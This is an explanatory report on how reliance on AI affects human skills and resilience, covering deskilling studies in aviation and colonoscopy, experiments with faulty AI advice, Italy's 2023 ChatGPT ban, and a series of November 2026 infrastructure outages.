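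Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to act on it in time. During the airspeed fault, half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times. Most correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added power. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults.

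These results don't prove deskilling, though they are often taken as proof, because the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Some of them may never have been good at diagnosing a blocked airspeed sensor. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives stronger evidence that such skills fade. Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising faults. That is a clear case of deskilling, but it came from not flying at all rather than from flying with automation.

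The simulator study also provides some evidence about pilots' awareness. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the automation does gradually lose the ability to do it themselves.

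A correlation among only 16 pilots can't establish that daydreaming caused worse navigation. Less careful pilots might do both. To isolate the effect of lost awareness, researchers would need to take equally skilled pilots, have half watch the automation for an hour while the rest fly by hand, and then give both groups the same fault. Forgotten skills could not explain a difference between the groups, because both would have started with the same skills.

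Hand-flying skills also fade eventually. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft. Casner and colleagues had also seen some of this "rustiness", so the two studies disagree mostly about how serious it is.

For most critical services, navigation and diagnosis are a better comparison than manual tasks, because the work is mostly mental. A grid operator without AI has to work out the state of the network, decide what to do next and spot faulty readings.

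### When AI advice goes bad

An outage at least tells staff that they are on their own. With silent degradation, they first have to notice that anything is wrong.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) proposes the Resilience Stress Test, which compares people's performance after an AI deteriorates with their performance before. For example, an ambulance dispatcher might make 80% of decisions correctly with a good AI, then 40% in the first hour after it goes wrong and 60% in the second. Dividing by the original 80% gives 0.5 and 0.75, so the dispatcher lost half of their original performance at the lowest point and preserved 62.5% of it on average. Averaging over time matters because a brief lapse and a lasting collapse can have the same lowest point.

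Liu applied the method to data from five earlier studies, only one of which changed the AI's reliability partway through. In that study, 100 people chose moves in thirty chess positions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the AI gave good advice 80% of the time in the first twenty positions and 20% of the time in the last ten.

In the ten positions before the change, this group's final choices were good 69.6% of the time. That fell to 20.8% in the next five positions and recovered to 32.8% in the last five. Averaged across those two sets of five, the rate was 38.5% of its earlier level. About one in twelve players got back to 90% of their own previous level.

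The moves the players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the players could still play as well as before. They trusted the AI when they shouldn't have, and abandoned good moves for bad ones. Their score of 20.8% was close to what they would have scored by copying the AI.

The measure has a weakness for planning a fallback. The chess players' baseline was their performance with a good AI, so some of the "loss" is only the end of useful help. If the dispatcher would get 50% right alone and completely ignored the broken AI, the measure would still give 0.625, even though the dispatcher had lost none of their own ability. An operator would also need to know how its staff performed before they had the AI.

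The trip-planning study shows why accuracy after bad advice should be compared with accuracy before it. In the study, 258 people answered planning questions, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. When the advice was wrong, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it. Final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task and tended to be lower on the more complex ones, but the accuracy of first answers varied almost as much, so most of the gap came from the difficulty of the questions.

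Bad advice did more harm in two other studies that Liu reanalysed. Among 244 people judging art, it cut correct answers from 51.2% to 34.0%. Among 223 people with an average of more than fifteen years' experience in dermatology, it cut correct diagnoses from 51.0% to 43.9%. Expertise may have limited the harm in the dermatology study, but that group also accepted good advice less often. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they changed their minds about 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art study.

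A person who ignores the AI altogether would look very resilient in a test that included only bad advice. In the art study, people who were best at resisting wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. An operator therefore has to test staff with both right and wrong advice.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the AI, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

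This drop is not directly comparable with the one in dermatology, because Dratsch's figures compare good advice with bad, while Liu's compare people's answers before and after bad advice. Doctors could do much worse with bad advice than with good and still be more accurate on average with a fallible AI than without it. Even so, getting less than half of the cases right when the advice is bad is a poor result for specialists who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

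Some of this trust is not specific to AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians inaccurate advice about chest X-rays. Diagnoses got worse whether the physicians thought the advice came from an AI or from a human expert. Wrong advice from an AI can still do more harm, because many hospitals may use the same system.

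Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In one of the reanalysed studies, a tutorial taught people to judge their own performance more accurately, but they did no better when an AI misled them. However, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, also cited by Liu and his co-authors, found that interfaces that made people think harder about the AI's recommendations reduced overreliance on them. People liked those interfaces less, so a company that chose software based on staff preferences might well choose an interface that does less to prevent overreliance.

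In all of these experiments, the AI's errors appeared abruptly or in scattered cases. In the control room, errors might instead grow by a few megawatts a month. A slow decline gives people more time to notice but less to notice on any given day, and we can't tell from the chess result which matters more.

### From an hour's trial to a working life

The trials that removed AI are good evidence that it can stop people learning. They are much weaker evidence of deskilling, because most participants hadn't already mastered the skill, and even the high-school study involved only four sessions. In the programming study, the quiz came minutes after the task. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells AI models to programmers, acknowledges that the result may not predict long-term skill development.

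Longer exposure could make the effects larger or smaller. Small losses could add up over years, especially if new recruits never face a difficult case alone. But an engineer who has handled hundreds of faults has learned the skill much more thoroughly than a student with an hour's practice, and may keep using parts of it every day. Real operators also have colleagues, manuals and a strong reason to get things right.

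Longer experiments are scarce. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people checked claims with AI help for several weeks. They were more accurate with the AI, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined from week to week. This is a warning sign, though several weeks is a short time compared with a career.

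*Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did better on data science tasks when they had AI. According to Shen and Tamkin, the researchers who ran it compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their extra ability once the AI was taken away. The consultants were experienced professionals, but data science was new to them, so the trial tested whether they had learned it, not whether they had lost the skills of their own profession.

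Many trials with doctors never take the AI away. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, gave physicians live suggestions while they interviewed simulated patients. Such trials can show whether AI improves a diagnosis, but a hospital planning for an outage needs to know how the same doctors would do without AI after two years of using it. The best-known evidence on this comes from a non-experimental study of colonoscopy, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls contested.

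No regulator would let researchers pick hospitals at random and leave their staff to lose a vital skill for five years, but an operator could run a milder experiment on its forecasters. It could test them all without AI before the system arrives, randomly choose half to keep forecasting by hand on some shifts, and retest everyone each year. If the other half declined from their own starting scores, that would be deskilling. Testing recruits separately would show how much they had never learned. In a simulator, the operator could measure loss of awareness by handing control to some people after an hour of watching the AI and to others after an hour of doing the work themselves. It could also measure misplaced trust there by including a few wrong forecasts among the right ones.

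## Studies of workplaces before, during and after AI use

Late in 2021, four colonoscopy centres in Poland began using AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others, so their records show how well the same doctors performed without AI before it arrived and after they had got used to it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced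 to 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

The comparison covers 795 unassisted colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 648 from after. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years' experience. Allowing for chance, the true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

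The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and about as many cancers (six in the first period and eight in the second). So the adenomas they missed were probably the less dangerous kind, although advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection.

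The mix of patients changed a little. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but it can't account for unrecorded differences, and for 37% of patients the records didn't give the reason for the colonoscopy.

The workload changed more, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been busier overall, because these figures leave out the screening work they had stopped doing. There is also no record of how long they spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which would have shown whether they were rushing. Patients from the waiting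 lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

The size of the fall varied widely between centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the best centres could be regression to the mean. An unusually high rate over three months is probably due partly to luck, which is unlikely to last. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it explains the overall fall poorly, because the centres were not chosen for their high rates that autumn. A few individuals may have had a large effect on the result. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall was small enough to be chance.

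On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. If AI normally helps, something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Doctors becoming less attentive could explain this, but so could patients having fewer adenomas.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The endoscopists averaged 42 unassisted diagnostic colonoscopies each in the first period and 34 in the second, so they were still practising, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build. It seems more likely that they had got used to a marker on the screen and searched less actively without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. Such a habit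 might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study didn't follow the doctors for long enough to show whether it is.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation" in a letter published under the same title as the study. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can put less effort into spotting them and more into other tasks, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. They argue that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or misleading, and they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Their advice is sensible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had become better at anything else.

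The real decline could also be larger than reported, because the study didn't count sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer and are harder to spot. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that including these lesions might make the effect larger. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

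### Three years of colonoscopies in Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving even in the rooms without AI, and those who had started lower stayed about the same.

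The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but noted that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also contrasted the result with Poland, where it mistakenly said the fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All the Polish doctors were experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, later pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found more cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published alongside, Okumura's team gave the numbers as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that the cancers were about two centimetres across on average, so AI would hardly have helped anyone see them, and that the two groups of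 patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. If so, similar differences could also have affected the comparison in Poland.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Polish one compares doctors just before and just after AI arrived, whereas the Japanese one follows doctors' performance over three years of using it. Doctors in both countries also kept doing a large share of their work without AI, which matters more for judging whether they could take over if it failed. Neither study shows what would happen if a hospital left the AI on every day for ten years.

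Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from their figures that most trials of AI for colonoscopy may exaggerate how much it helps. The doctors in the comparison group use AI on other days, which may make them worse at working without it. A large study makes it unlikely that this explains all of the measured benefit. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) randomised whole facilities instead of days. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, 42 with the AI devices and 97 as controls. Detection was higher where doctors had the devices, whatever their level of skill.

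A hospital could gain overall even if its doctors got worse without AI. A review of 20 trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the rate rises by 8 points when the AI is running and falls by 6 points when it isn't, the hospital's average rate will be higher with AI as long as it runs more than about 43% of the time. If the comparison doctors in those trials had already lost 6 points from earlier AI use, the true gain is only 2 points, and the AI would have to run more than 75% of the time. Most hospital software easily does. A colonoscopy centre, unlike an emergency department, can also usually ask patients to come back the next week if the AI breaks down.

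The average may hide a difference between generations. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career doctors looked for themselves first and used the AI as a second check. Most of the late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the AI. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common this pattern is. But if it is general, tests of today's experienced staff will make a department look better prepared than it will be in twenty years.

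### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. The block created what economists call a natural experiment, because people in Italy lost access while similar people elsewhere kept it. Two teams studied it using dated records of programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

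Both teams compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries. For example, if output had risen by 9% in France and Portugal and by 2% in Italy, they would estimate that the ban reduced Italian output by about 6%. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the time of year.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that the ban had little effect on experienced programmers, except that they resolved reported problems slightly less often. Less experienced programmers became more productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 open-source developers and found that output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Beginners' output fell by 15.2% and had not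 fully recovered four weeks after access came back.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Main measure of output | Whether a programmer produced anything that day | Number of projects, code updates and proposed changes each week |
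| Less experienced group | Accounts opened in 2017 or later | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect on that group | About 2 points more likely to produce something on a given day, from 23% | Output down 15.2% |
| Effect on more experienced people | Little change | No significant change |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Software takes weeks of writing, testing and feedback, so four days may be too few for the damage to appear. But in Bonabi and colleagues' own results, output was already down 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes all four of those days.

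The difference in measures could explain more. Suppose a beginner used to upload twenty changes in one day with ChatGPT's help, and during the ban uploads four a day for three days. Their productive days have tripled, but their total output has fallen from twenty changes to twelve. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their pattern held when they counted actions. The groups also differ, because an account opened in 2017 could belong to someone with six years' experience. None of this fully explains why one team found that beginners did better and the other that they did much worse.

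Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they then had to repair. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. That explanation was reasonable in 2023, but models have improved so much since then that it is a bad guide to what would happen now.

It is also unclear how much access to AI the Italians lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as people typed, stayed available. Many more Italians also began searching for VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Neither team knew who had been using ChatGPT. If only a third of the Italian developers had, an average loss of 6.4% across all of them would mean an average loss of about 19% among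 those who had. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that natural experiments generally show smaller gains from AI than controlled trials, where the gains run from 20% to 60%. Averages diluted in this way may be one reason for the difference.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers used a programming language for the first time 8.4% less often during the ban, although the evidence for this is weaker than for output. They take this as a sign that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. It does seem to help them try new things, but Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that people can do this without learning them.

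The teams do agree that experienced programmers mostly carried on as before. But ChatGPT was then four months old, and those programmers had all gained their experience without such a tool. Both studies also predate today's coding agents, which can write a whole program, run it and fix what doesn't work. A programmer who loses an agent today may have to take over a half-finished program that no human has read, while one who lost ChatGPT in 2023 lost a source of answers and snippets.

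### Four days without a chatbot

GitHub's records can show that output fell, but not what people did when they got stuck. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users of language models in South Korea who agreed to go without them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. All ten wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

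Some participants postponed tasks until the study was over. Others lowered their standards, like a graduate student who stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Participants often underestimated how long work would take because they hadn't realised how much the models had been speeding it up. As a result, an English teacher had to rearrange a schedule and work overtime. Searching the web felt laborious. Several participants were reluctant to ask colleagues questions, though two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the AI.

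The study had only ten volunteers, too few to show how common its findings are, and it didn't measure their output or test their skills. It can still reveal problems that a continuity plan might overlook. For instance, a manager who asks staff how long a job would take without AI may get a sincere answer that is far too low. A real outage would also have been harder on the volunteers, who knew when their time without AI would start and end. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

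All ten said that language models had held back their skills, and the developer described himself as unable to "even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skills. Both could be true. The teacher who ran out of time may have been as capable as ever but had a timetable that was only manageable with AI, and the student could not have lost the skill of coding without ChatGPT because he or she had never done it.

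*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about ChatGPT's worldwide outage in December 2024, in which people expressed frustration and anxiety, made jokes and shared advice on coping. Oh and colleagues cite similar news coverage from November 2025, when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare took ChatGPT down again. Posts and news stories come disproportionately from the people an outage bothers most, so they can't be used to estimate how much work was lost. An employer could estimate that from its own records by comparing the work completed during the outage with the work completed in the same hours of other weeks. It would also have to count the work completed over the next several days, because staff who had only postponed their work would catch up.

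### Lost output and lost ability

A fall in output during an AI outage doesn't prove that anyone has lost the ability to work unaided. Suppose ten radiologists at a hospital each read 40 scans a day, and AI raises that to 60.

| | Scans read per day |
|---|---|
| Ten radiologists before the hospital bought AI | 400 |
| The same ten with AI | 600 |
| AI fails, and their skills are intact | 400 |
| AI fails, and each has become a quarter slower without it | 300 |
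| AI fails, and their skills are intact, but the hospital now employs seven | 280 |

When the AI fails and the ten radiologists still have their skills, the hospital loses a third of its output overnight but is no worse off than before it bought the AI. The hospital that cut three posts is in the worst position. Its remaining radiologists are each as good as ever, so testing their skills individually would reveal nothing wrong.

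The Polish study has a baseline from before the AI was introduced, which is why it attracted so much attention despite its weaknesses. The studies of the Italian ban mostly compare work during the ban with work in the weeks just before it, when people already had ChatGPT. A 15% fall in beginners' output could therefore mean that they had become worse programmers since ChatGPT's release, or that they had returned to their 2022 speed. Output recovers in both cases when the AI comes back, so an organisation that only counts finished work can't tell which has happened.

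## What recent outages show

When a large service fails, investigators can often trace how one fault spread and which safeguards didn't stop it. Six big organisations had outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) found no sign that they were related, and none was a cyberattack.

| Date | Organisation | What people lost | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services | A bug from a July update |
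| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and staff systems at more than 10,000 companies | A link between its recovery system and live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all US departures | Routers overloaded with data |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Aircraft weights and other data pilots need before take-off | A companywide technology failure |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logging in and moving money, for much of the day | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
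| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |

None of these organisations blamed AI. The outages are still relevant to services that depend on AI, because AI components rely on the same kinds of servers, networks and backup arrangements.

### An old bug at Microsoft

Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a Windows bug that affected only the set-up used by Exchange Online, its email service. The bug was on gateway servers, which connect users to the service, and it lay dormant for about four months. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting software Teams had shifted to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the bug made them freeze under the extra load.

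The service then automatically moved traffic away from the frozen servers, as it would after any breakdown. This can overload the servers that remain. In an invented example, ten servers share 800 requests a second. Each should handle up to 100, but a hidden bug makes it freeze above 90. With one server down for maintenance, the other nine get about 89 each and keep working. If another 40 requests a second then arrive from elsewhere, each gets about 93 and one freezes. The remaining eight now get 105 each, which is too many even for a server without the bug.

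According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), maintenance had taken out 14% of gateway capacity, and more than 80% of the affected gateway servers went down. Microsoft's safeguards for containing regional problems also failed, so the outage reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). The outage lasted nearly 24 hours.

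Moving traffic away from broken servers is a good defence when a few of them fail for unrelated reasons, but if they are failing because of the load, the moved traffic can overload the servers that still work.

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with email and Teams, even though the bug was in the email gateways. A company that had planned to use Copilot to help its staff cope without email would have lost both.

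### Workday's recovery test

Workday sells software that companies use for payroll and staff records. Like most such firms, it has a disaster recovery system, backup equipment that can take over if the main system is lost. On 13 November, a test of that system touched live data, according to Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). Kerravala describes an unintended connection between the recovery system and the live databases. Customers including Walmart and Target lost access to payroll, timekeeping, leave requests and benefits, according to Hindustan Times' *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (2026).

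The safeguard that failed was the separation between the two systems. Workday's fallback for a disaster had become the cause of one.

Limiting the damage a test can do is better than testing fallbacks less often. A hidden connection is dangerous even if nobody runs a test, and it might then first show up during a real emergency, when engineers are already busy. To limit the damage, a control room that practises with its backup forecaster could keep the backup's forecasts out of the live system until somebody approves them.

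### The day US flights stopped

On the afternoon of 13 November, the FAA, which runs air traffic control in the United States, halted nearly all departures. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The trouble had begun weeks earlier at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing copper lines with fibre. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician tried and failed to install new equipment at the facility on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had an undetected fault, and the equipment did not configure itself properly. The technician forced the change through, which flooded the backup copper line with signals.

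*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. That rate, 200 to 250 a second, is low for modern equipment, but much of the FAA's equipment is decades old. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., but delays and cancellations continued for three days.

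Officials and companies describe the cause differently:

- Bedford called it a "bad installation", which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported as the preliminary root cause.
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that L3Harris had misconfigured a router, which created a loop of data. He added that the contractor's technicians in Arkansas weren't adequately equipped to watch for problems, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).
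- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch to fibre.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the equipment's maker, said the device wasn't a router at all and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a device can follow its settings and still, on a faulty line, send messages that another company's equipment can't handle. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported Bedford as saying that three elements had to combine at exactly the same time, and that this revealed a design flaw.

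The main disagreement is about who should have prevented the outage, and everyone involved has an interest in the answer. L3Harris has a contract worth between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion to upgrade the network, and HPE sells the equipment. The government raised its request for air traffic control funding from $30 billion to $50 billion within days of the ground stop, so it has a reason to stress how old the network is. On 2 December, the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had tested, installed and monitored the equipment, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The official explanation may therefore change again.

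The parties dispute the poor monitoring less than any other failure. Duffy called the monitoring inadequate, and L3Harris promised to invest in improving it. Better monitoring might not have prevented the flood, but it could have helped engineers find the source sooner.

L3Harris had already installed 68 similar devices without trouble, so its record gave little warning of a failure. Even if those installations were a fair sample, 68 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%. They are also very weak evidence of what happens when an installation coincides with a faulty fibre line.

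Estimates of the number of flights affected range from nearly 10,000 to more than 20,000, mostly because sources counted different things. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations, but cautioned that the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the disruption at more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, which presumably includes delays. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of more than 20,000 disrupted flights.

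Two other cancellation figures match the FAA's less closely. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reported nearly 20,000, perhaps by counting delayed flights as cancelled. Burke's figure of nearly 10,000 is lower than the FAA's for no obvious reason. The FAA's count is the best available, but it is an upper limit on how many cancellations the ground stop directly caused.

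### Was AI involved?

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had expanded an $875 million AI planning tool to the airspace of all 22 centres. The tool, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where congestion will build up. Specialists at a single site near Washington use it to make recommendations, which the FAA's command centre passes to controllers to consider (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*).

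The timing made people suspicious. House Democrats had already requested an audit of SMART in October, complaining that frontline safety staff had little say in its development and received limited training.

Officials and the tool's developer, Air Space Intelligence, said SMART had nothing to do with the ground stop. The first denials came the same day, before anyone had established the cause, and from people with an obvious interest in the answer, so they would be weak evidence on their own. Later findings are much stronger evidence. The first installation attempt in El Dorado failed nearly three weeks before SMART's national expansion, the network recovered when L3Harris blocked two sites, and the testimony in December explained the flood without involving SMART.

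SMART could still become an AI dependency. In a trial around Washington, it helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. It can save time partly by describing storms more precisely. The FAA normally closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although aircraft could safely fly through some gaps in the weather.

Those blocks waste airspace, but they also leave spare room in case a storm moves in an unexpected direction. If SMART led airlines to fill that room and then failed during a storm, controllers would run short of airspace, just as a grid operator that has cut its reserve may run short of power when its AI forecast fails. At present SMART only gives advice and has been in national use for a few weeks, so controllers should still remember how to work without it.

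A broader suspicion is that AI makes outages more common because companies use it to write code and change their systems faster. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that boards have spent 18 months asking their technology teams for more AI and have rewarded speed over stability. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

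That pressure may well be harmful, but neither the survey nor Goldstein's argument links AI to the November outages. Goldstein describes their causes as "routine work on live systems". In El Dorado, a technician forced through a change. In a similar case in 2009, a technician from Harris, later part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. Workday's outage came from a recovery test, a kind of test companies ran long before they had AI to write code.

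Microsoft's outage leaves the most doubt about whether AI was involved. The term "latent defect" doesn't indicate who or what wrote the code, and AI could have written some of the July update. But programmers have always left bugs that appear only under unusual loads, so the defect isn't evidence that AI was involved. To settle the question, Microsoft would have to publish how it wrote and tested the change.

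Even if AI wrote safer code than people do, it could increase the number of outages by letting companies make more changes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, so it has two outages a month. If AI lets it make 3,000 changes a month, each half as likely to cause an outage, it has three. Someone who measured failures per change would conclude that the software had become more reliable, even though customers would notice more interruptions.

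AI can also reduce how long operators can safely wait before installing security fixes. As chief information officer of Chicago, Goldstein used to delay fixes while other organisations found out whether they broke anything. Now AI helps people find security flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 of them in November, and attackers have begun exploiting some flaws within days. Operators therefore risk an attack if they wait, but installing a fix at once can still cause an outage. AI could plausibly make critical services less stable in this way, even those that don't use it. This doesn't explain Microsoft's failure, though, because that bug went unnoticed for four months and a delay of a week or two would not have caught it.

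### When the AI supply fails

AI played at most an incidental part in the November cases. An outage of the AI itself tests dependency more directly, but much less public information is available about such outages.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, chatbots from three competing companies, all went down on the same day in early September 2026. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) attributes this to cloud infrastructure that the companies share. If that is correct, a hospital with contracts for all three would have had no fallback among them. But the source is a newsletter rather than an engineering report, and other explanations are possible. For example, when one chatbot fails, its users may overload the others by switching to them.

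The three chatbots' problems could also have coincided by chance. If each chatbot has a noticeable problem on one day in ten, independently of the others, all three will have one on the same day about once every three years. Such a coincidence would worry an operator less than a shared cloud would, because the three problems might not overlap within the day. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the exact start and end times of each outage and a list of the equipment the companies share.

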